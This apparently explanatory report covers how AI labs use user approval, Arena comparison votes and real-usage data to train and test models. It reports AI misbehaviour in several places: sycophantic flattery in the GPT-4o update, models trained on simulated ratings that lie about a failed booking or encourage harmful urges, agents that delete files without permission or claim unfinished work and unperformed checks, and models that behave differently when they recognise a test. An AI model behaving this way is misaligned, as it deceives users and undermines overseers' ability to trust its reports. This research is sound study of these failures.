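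Later versions relied on other improvements. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* credits data written by models, better engineering data and a wide range of simulated tasks. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) credits a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder problems. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7% but behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 51.8%, so owning Cursor's data was not enough to get the top score on Cursor's own test. The comparison is weak evidence of how much feedback helps, because Anthropic also has many programmers among its users.

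Cursor's plans also suggest that it lacked computing power more than feedback. When it announced Composer 2.5, it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing power, and expected "a major leap in model capability". When it joined SpaceX, it again stressed access to more processors.

### When tasks last for hours

When Jackson and colleagues described the five-hour loop, users usually reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to start working in the background and return to the user only every few hours. A programmer who reacts every ten minutes in an eight-hour day would give Cursor 48 reactions. If each task takes four hours, that falls to two, unless the programmer runs many tasks at once. Cursor's Projects feature works over much longer periods. According to Lindh's *Introducing Projects*,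 it keeps track of a body of work for months and delegates parts of it to thousands of agents.

Long tasks also make it harder to keep the data fresh. If Cursor releases a version every five hours and a task takes twenty hours, the version that started the task is four updates old by the time the user judges the result. Cursor has worked to shorten its release cycle, but Cassano expects that it will have to lengthen the cycle for this reason.

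Jackson and colleagues also see an advantage, because the user judges a finished result instead of a single edit. A programmer who can run the whole feature can better judge whether it works than one who has seen only its first ten lines. But that judgment covers hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the training program has to work out which decisions led to it, which is called the credit assignment problem. If the model calls a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of good calls, the final reward barely changes, so the model hardly learns to avoid the mistake.

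For Composer 2.5, Cursor dealt with this by adding a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. It then used the hint to train the model, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues used users' complaints. Users don't have to supply the hint, but they are still the best judges of whether the finished work was what they wanted.

Tasks that take many hours are also where frontier models now compete, and labs can train models on them without customers. SpaceXAI weighted Grok 4.7's reinforcement learning towards such tasks. With enough processors, a lab can run many attempts at a twenty-hour problem in parallel and have them all graded the next day.

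## When does training on user approval make a model worse?

Cursor can reward its models for edits that programmers keep. Most chatbot conversations don't show whether people used the answer, so labs have also rewarded models for answers that users say they like. These rewards contributed to a failure at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

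### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, using reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

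OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred this version to the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions.

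The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and users began complaining immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

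OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with the same update without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

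### How a reward for approval favours flattery

Approval is a stand-in for quality. It is often a good one, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But suppose the owner of the March spreadsheet is proud of the faulty formula and asks the model to confirm the total. An accurate answer points out that 31 March is missing, while a flattering one congratulates the user. Say that the accurate answer earns 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and the flattering one earns 0.3 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, then

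total reward = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval

| Weight on approval | Accurate answer | Flattering answer | Higher reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Accurate |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.42 | Accurate |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Accurate |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.66 | Flattering |

The preference flips when user approval has a weight of about 0.55, even though accuracy still counts for nearly half the reward. Several small changes could together push the weight past that point even if none would do so alone, which would fit OpenAI's account.

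How much the flip matters depends on how hard the lab trains. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

and β is the strength of optimisation. If the model originally flatters 20% of the time and β is 50, a weight of 0.5 reduces flattery to 2%, whereas a weight of 0.6 raises it to 83%.

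A reward can work under gentle training but fail under strong training. Suppose every correction scores 0.6, while one in 100 flattering answers is especially charming and scores 0.9, and the rest score 0.4. Corrections score better on average, so with training strength β at 5, flattery falls from 20% of answers to 9%. With β at 20, it rises to 50%, because the charming answer now gets most of the extra weight. This is over-optimisation, in which training harder on a proxy eventually worsens the quality it is meant to measure.

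Shapira and colleagues also tested existing scoring models. They wrote questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, then generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, agreement with the wrong answer increased on those questions and decreased on the others. Strong optimisation therefore makes a model more truthful wherever truthful replies already score higher.

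They suspect that users are worse raters than independent annotators, because a user whose prompt contains a misconception will tend to reward an answer that repeats it. They did not test this, but if they are right, a lab would get better data by paying independent annotators to rate the answers than from its own users' clicks.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has tested a reward for user approval on its live chatbot. Users can put a heart on a reply, but do so for only about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They then used the predictions as a reward in training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). Three versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and each answered at least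 a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. As the "bye" column shows, the model got some of them by learning to say goodbye, in some cases turn after turn to a user who was still typing. People often close a conversation with a heart, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

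The helpfulness score comes from another model, trained on paid annotators' judgements of conversation, instruction following and reasoning. The score fell partly because the training budget is limited, so using more of it to increase user approval leaves less for helpfulness. The trade-off was mild at the lower weight, where Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes. A lab can evidently use some approval data safely if it also measures the qualities that might get worse.

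### Manipulating the users who reward it

Flattery is a fairly harmless way for a model to win approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for more harmful ones by repeatedly training small open models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to question whether the trip was a good idea.

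In another setting, simulated users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to return to drug use, and some rewarded the model for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing this. When a second AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but became better at talking users out of their trips. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, presumably because they lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

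The researchers designed these users to be exploitable, so the experiment cannot show how often real ratings would teach a model to manipulate. It does show a disadvantage of user ratings compared with paid ones, because a user's messages reveal what that user wants to hear, while a model usually has no information about the individual annotator who will judge its answer.

### How much real ratings favour flattery

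People favour agreeable answers less strongly than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points among crowdworkers rating for Anthropic and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of this preference was harmless, since people also prefer a model that agrees with them when they are right.

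On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, however, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was −2.3 in Community Alignment. This suggests that flattery depends heavily on who the raters are and what they think they are judging. A lab could reduce flattery by checking which kinds of claims its ratings cover and rebalancing the mix.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured both accuracy and user approval for versions of GPT-5.4-mini given different instructions. In a test of whether the model stuck to correct answers when challenged, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy or get feedback on an email, and they rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. They may have objected to its manner more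 than its accuracy, because the policy questions had no right answer. Users rated two flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one, so more flattery doesn't always win more approval.

Training on approval is also not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models seem to have picked up most of the habit earlier, from pretraining and from imitating example answers. But the preference training used fixed sets of compared answers, which is a weaker test than reinforcement learning that rewards a model for pleasing users.

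Replacing users with AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. That model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judges' instructions played down those values.

### What approval adds to capability

In Meta's experiment, training on user approval mainly made the model's tone more cheerful. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. These changes make a product more pleasant, but they have little to do with whether a model can rebuild a company's accounts.

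Sycophancy makes models less reliable, and current models are still sycophantic. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei et al., 2026) had an AI model play a user who holds a false belief and never gives in. On factual questions, GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed the false belief within five turns in 25% of conversations and within 25 turns in 65%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 51% and 97%. Few real users are so persistent, and these rates include a few conversations in which the model did not know the answer to begin with.

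Tang and colleagues analysed cases in which a model gave in and its reasoning could be read. In 50 to 89% of these cases, the reasoning still contained the correct position. The models had the knowledge, but their answers didn't reflect it. Training a model not to give in would therefore improve its reliability more than its frontier capability.

### Who discovered the problem?

The GPT-4o failure also counts in favour of deployment, because public use exposed within two days what OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone and style. The misleading evidence in the A/B tests had also come from users, but OpenAI saw only totals of their ratings and continued use. After the launch, users described what was wrong and posted examples, which made the pattern obvious.

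Yet OpenAI could probably have found the problem without the public, by running a standard test and paying more attention to its expert testers. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

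They would have been less likely to reveal how seriously flattery could affect some people. In March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders had begun receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI later said that one of its biggest lessons from the episode was that people were increasingly using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A lab may need public use to learn that it should test for such effects.

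### What labs now do with ratings

OpenAI now treats problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) explains that the company has changed how it uses feedback and is trying to measure long-term usefulness. OpenAI has also worked with more than 90 physicians on scoring guides for difficult conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it had the new model answer a sample of earlier users' conversations, with identifying details removed, and automatically labelled the replies for safety problems. This lets the lab use conversations to find faults without rewarding the model for pleasing users.

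Ratings can also serve as a check before release. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score from the model that predicts heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in users' actual reactions. Han and colleagues recommend using this score to stop releases that users would like less, but only alongside tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Choosing the version with the best ratings also optimises for ratings, and OpenAI picked its most flattering candidate in much the same way.

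Longer-term measures have a similar weakness. OpenAI tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because it considers this a sign of usefulness. But users also returned more often to the flattering GPT-4o. The number of visits doesn't show whether someone came back because the model fixed their spreadsheet or because it flattered them.

Rewarding completed tasks avoids much of this. If Williams and colleagues had checked the booking system instead of asking the user, the model would have gained nothing by lying. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a unit test or proof checker rewards a wrong answer, the check contains a mistake that somebody can fix. But a reward for approval may be working as intended when it favours flattery, because people did prefer the flattering answer. Measures of completed work can still leave loopholes. Composer, for example, asked needless questions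 to avoid risky edits.

A lab can also check completed work in simulations, but users are harder to replace when the results show up only in their own lives. If someone asks whether to leave a job, it may take a year to find out whether the advice was good, and a thumbs-up given the same day records only how the user felt on reading it.

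## What do public model comparison sites give to labs?

Public comparison sites let a lab find out which answers people prefer without having many users of its own. Arena, first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The site lets visitors use models from dozens of developers for free and asks them to judge the answers. Labs test models there before release and receive some of the visitors' conversations.

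### From votes to ratings

In Arena's standard mode, a visitor types a request and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and then the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

Simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, which gives every model a strength β and assumes that

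P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi))

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them into ratings like those of chess players. By the usual chess convention, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

For a 100-point lead, this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64 of every 100 comparisons, leaving ties aside. A 17-point lead corresponds to only 52 wins.

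The ratings show what voters preferred, which may not be what was correct. If two models each write a formula for the March total, a visitor who doesn't test the formulas may vote for the one with the nicer explanation, even if that formula leaves out 31 March. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena's voters also tend to favour flattery on some questions. Arena's style control adjustment estimates how much features such as length and formatting affect votes. In July 2026 Arena also launched a ranking that gives factual accuracy a default weight of 25%. To build the ranking, it labelled more than two million factual claims that models had made in visitors' conversations.

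### Data for labs with few users

A lab that tests an unreleased model on Arena gets data as well as a rating. Under the original policy from LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, the developer received a sample of up to 20% of the votes. Under the current rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena shares conversation data from these tests to help developers improve their models, after removing personal information. Commercial terms would usually keep such conversations out of training.

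Developers that run their models on their own servers also receive every request that Arena sends to those models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models have far fewer users than ChatGPT, collected 567,319 records this way. That is about eleven times the 50,000 examples on which Kleine Buening and colleagues trained their models. It is tiny compared with ChatGPT's traffic, but a lab that pays people to judge the answers needs only a sample of requests.

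Both newcomers and the largest labs have used these tests. DeepSeek tested prototypes on the site months before its R1 model became famous in the West, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit". LMArena confirmed that "Nano Banana", the popular name of a Google image model, was originally its codename on the site.

Labs have benefited unevenly. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data on Arena and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. The team included Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, and many researchers at Cohere. They began investigating after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to visitors less often than its competitors.

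Some labs got more data from Arena than others, partly because it did not show all models equally often. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Labs could also get more data by submitting more models. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

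LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that open models accounted for 40.9% of its comparisons, not the 8.8% it understood the paper to claim. Singh and colleagues' figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%, close to LMArena's own figure. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large labs had more of those models.

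### What Arena's data taught a small model

Singh and colleagues tested whether the data was useful for training. They trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model to imitate example answers, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples coming from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction, mathematics, coding and multilingual data. They trained each copy for 1,300 steps of 128 examples.

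They then used GPT-4o to judge the copies' answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. They also gave each copy MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of school and university subjects.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

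The model's win rate rose by 112%, which brought it level with Llama, but its MMLU scores fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains did not carry over to tasks outside Arena.

That conclusion is plausible, but MMLU mostly tests what a model learned in pretraining, so it probably wouldn't detect an improvement in programming or in following long instructions. The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of votes, because the copies learned from Arena's requests and the answers to them. Some of the gain may have come from imitating stronger models' answers, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment with user complaints.

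Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 30% added 19.2 points to the win rate, while going from 30% to 70% added only 7.2. A lab may therefore get most of the benefit from a moderate sample. Singh and colleagues add that a lab can benefit without training on the conversations, for example by using them to decide how to mix its other data or to guide the creation of synthetic data.

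Training on recent prompts from a comparison site can help a lab rank higher there, because visitors repeat some prompts and favor certain topics. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. In a published sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

LMArena objected that the experiment could not show that Arena data would improve a model's rating on the live site, by 112% or any other amount, because no people had voted in it. Arena-Hard's rankings do have a 98.6% correlation with the site's, but the correlation may be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena's conversations.

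In October 2026, Arena published a result that did involve human voters. It trained FLUX.2-dev, an openly available image generator, on five million of its users' votes together with scores from written grading criteria. The model rose to second place in the live ranking of image generators. So people's votes can help improve a model in other people's judgement, although Arena's summary doesn't separate the effect of the votes from that of the criteria. Preference is also a closer measure of capability for images than for spreadsheets, because a picture that people like is often what the customer wanted.

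### Publishing the best of many variants

Singh and colleagues estimated how many unreleased models labs were testing by collecting 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, as well as ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that process images. These counts assume the models' answers were correct, and the makers of 14 other variants remained unknown.

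Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the score, even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that each gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Chance alone will typically move its win rate about 1.6 percentage points away from the true 50% (0.5 / √1000). Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating is typically off by about 11 points in one direction or the other. The highest of many such ratings will nearly always be one that chance has raised. On average,

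excess of the best rating = c × 347 / √(votes per variant)

where c is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. For 27 variants, c is about 2.0.

| Variants tested | Average excess with 1,000 votes each | Average excess with 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

LMArena's own analysis found an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Even this small an excess can change a model's rank, because many models have similar ratings. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the ratings did not really differ. But a lab that can choose which rating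 to publish still benefits from the error.

Singh and colleagues also simulated much larger gains, of around 100 points from ten variants. LMArena pointed out that this number depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. A gain that large would require voters to actually like some variants much more than others. In a live test, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between, though chance could explain some of that gap too.

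As new votes come in, luck affects a model's score less, but real differences in popularity remain. A lab that picks the most popular of 27 variants is therefore optimising its model for voters' taste, even if it never trains on their votes. OpenAI did much the same with its flattering GPT-4o update. LMArena describes this kind of selection as a service to labs, saying it "helps providers identify their best models, and that is a good thing".

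Llama 4 shows how far a popular variant can differ from the product. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version that ranked above GPT-4o. Arena complained in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also added the publicly downloadable version to the ranking.

### What Arena changed

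The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing had been a secret. LMArena pointed out that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and that Cohere had tested nine such models since January 2025. But the original policy described how to test "an unreleased model". LMArena did not promise to state that every developer could test several variants until it replied to the paper. A later version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* includes that statement.

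LMArena also promised to list the models it retires and to label some scores as provisional. At first it planned to use the label only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under its April 2026 rules, the score of any model tested anonymously before release stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that wants its model ranked shortly before launch must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release.

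These rules address most of the effect of luck, as well as cases like Llama 4. Arena did not adopt the two changes that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent: a ban on withdrawing scores and a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Developers can still test as many variants as Arena has room for, receive the results privately and release only their favourite.

### Ranking agents on real work

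*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) draws on Singh and colleagues' findings to argue that vote-based rankings measure how persuasive a model is to typical users with typical questions, rather than how well it performs in long tasks with real consequences. Since June 2026, Arena has tried to measure performance on such tasks with a ranking based on Agent Mode, in which a model can search the web, write files and run commands on a computer.

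Visitors to Agent Mode don't compare two answers. The site assigns each session to a randomly chosen model and records what happens. The score is a difference between averages:

effect of a model = average result with that model − average result with an average model

If users confirm success in 62% of one model's tasks and 55% of the average model's, the model's effect is +7 points. Because the site assigns models at random, a model cannot score higher just because it attracts more skilled users or easier tasks. A lab cannot make this comparison from its own records, which cover only its own models.

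Since November, Arena has averaged four measures:

- how often users confirm that a task is complete;
- whether they praise the model more than they complain;
- whether the model's next response succeeds after a user corrects it;
- how quickly the model recovers when one of its own commands fails.

In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code and 8.9% debugging it. About a third of recent sessions ended with the model processing at least 128,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a novel. These tasks are much closer to frontier capability than casual chat is. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered more than a million sessions and 69 models, and put Claude Fable 5.2 first by a wide margin.

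Three of the four measures still depend on what users notice, and Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as finished, which it calls "bluffing". The fourth, recovery from failed commands, doesn't require users' opinions, but a lab can measure it just as well on a simulated computer.

The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October, measures some failures that users miss. It counts how often agents act without permission, attribute to the user things that the evidence contradicts, or claim to have completed work they have not done. Even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they never performed. Reports like these could help a lab find faults that its own tests overlooked.

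The number of sessions limits which faults a comparison site can reveal. The first Alignment Index compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions, or about 3,300 per model if Arena divided them evenly. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 sessions would appear about three times for each model. One that occurs once in a million would probably not appear, but it would occur about 300 times a day in a product with 300 million daily conversations. A comparison site can therefore replace a public launch for finding common problems, but not for finding very rare ones. It would also be unlikely to reveal what happens when people rely on the same chatbot for months.

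### What labs pay for

In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations to labs and other companies through a service called AI Evaluations. Customers get a detailed analysis of how people judged a model, samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. LMArena promised that the payments would not affect how it ranked released models. The site had about three million monthly users when the service launched, and by June 2026 the company counted more than ten million.

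By then the company's annualised revenue had reached $100 million, or a little over $8 million a month. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this was more than three times the December level, but that customers pay for what they use and have no subscription. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

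These sales are good evidence that companies value other people's judgements of their models. They also suggest that having many users doesn't give a lab all the judgements it wants. Constantin writes that every major lab uses Arena, and some of those labs have hundreds of millions of users. A ChatGPT user normally sees only OpenAI's answers, so OpenAI's ratings don't show whether the same person would have preferred Claude's. Arena can make that comparison before a lab releases a model, while the lab still has time to change it.

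Arena's revenue doesn't show that the feedback makes models more capable. Arena argued in April 2025 that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation to "speed up model development", but it was describing a service it hoped to sell. A lab might instead buy evaluations to choose between finished variants, to adjust a model's tone, or to get a high ranking to advertise. Some customers are not labs, and Arena's announcements don't separate their payments from those of labs.

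If Arena closed, a lab with enough money could replace much of what it supplies by paying people to compare the lab's unreleased model with competitors' products, without telling them which was which. The lab would lose the variety of requests that millions of volunteers bring, and advertising based on its own ranking would convince fewer customers. But it could also attract volunteers, as the data company Scale AI did for SEAL Showdown, a rival ranking launched in September 2025 with voters from more than 100 countries. The voters are unpaid but get free access to models that would normally cost hundreds of dollars a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Such sites can be short-lived, however. Yupp, another Arena rival, closed in March 2026.

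## What do labs learn from usage without training on it, and does it change their research?

Companies that buy evaluations from Arena learn how good their models are, even if they never train on the votes. A lab can also learn from how people use its own products. Users run into faults that the lab's tests missed, and their conversations show what people want a model to do. The lab can act on both without training on anything users write.

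### Why tests miss failures

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes three weaknesses of the tests that labs run before a release. The prompts may cover too few of the ways people use the model. Many are deliberately extreme, so a model's failure rate on them reveals little about its failure rate in ordinary conversations. Models can also often recognise that they are being tested, which may change how they behave.

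The researchers measured how easily tests can be recognised. They collected GPT-5.2's work on real conversations and on several tests, then asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to tell the two kinds of work apart. A monitor also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about how its work would be checked.

| Source of the work | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about being checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
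| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |

Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, made most of the tests recognizable as tests. This is a serious problem when testing whether a model deceives people, because a model that behaves well only when it expects to be checked would pass. It hardly affects mathematics tests, since the model still has to solve the problems.

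A high average score can also hide failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the same five models averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries. Given several chances, they succeeded on every family, so their failures came more from inconsistency than from lack of ability.

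Small error rates add up for anyone who relies on a model repeatedly. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent of each other, a user who asks for twelve monthly totals has a 69% chance (0.97¹²) of getting twelve correct answers.

The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But models show a similar weakness on ordinary benchmarks. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded school mathematics problems for 21 models. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved in the original wording. The models were not especially strong, but a benchmark with one wording per problem would miss this kind of failure in a strong model too.

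### Faults that users noticed

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its models. According to the company's postmortem, quoted by Willison, its evaluations had missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Commentators cited in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) saw Anthropic's use of three hardware platforms to run Claude as part of the difficulty. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident log, shows that it had found the causes and put fixes in place by 12 September.

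Something similar happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three changes, each meant to improve the product.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper and faster resumption | A bug kept clearing it on every turn, so Claude became forgetful |
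| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one evaluation |

At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent reports or posted reproducible examples. But it initially struggled to distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it took more than a week to find the cause of the bug.

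Anthropic's response suggests it could have caught some of this without users. An internal experiment had made the bug harder to reproduce, so more of its staff will now use the exact version customers get. When the company repeated its automated code review with more context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. All three faults were in the software around the model, so users' reports helped restore abilities Claude already had rather than add new ones.

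OpenAI also looks for failures that nobody has reported. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges search past conversations for users whose mood gets worse, then consider whether ChatGPT was to blame. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. The judges also found some problems that users did not seem to have noticed.

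One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows and made no backup. The user ran it, then complained that all the data was gone. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without that complaint. From that one complaint, OpenAI can generate any number of ambiguous deletion requests and test whether a model asks what the user means.

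### Forecasting a new model's failures

Labs can also use old conversations to predict how a new model will fail. Williams and colleagues describe deployment simulation, a method OpenAI used before releasing GPT-5.4. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. AI graders then count known kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and look for new kinds. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

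The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases. They compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases that both methods covered, the real rate of a problem had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in seven.

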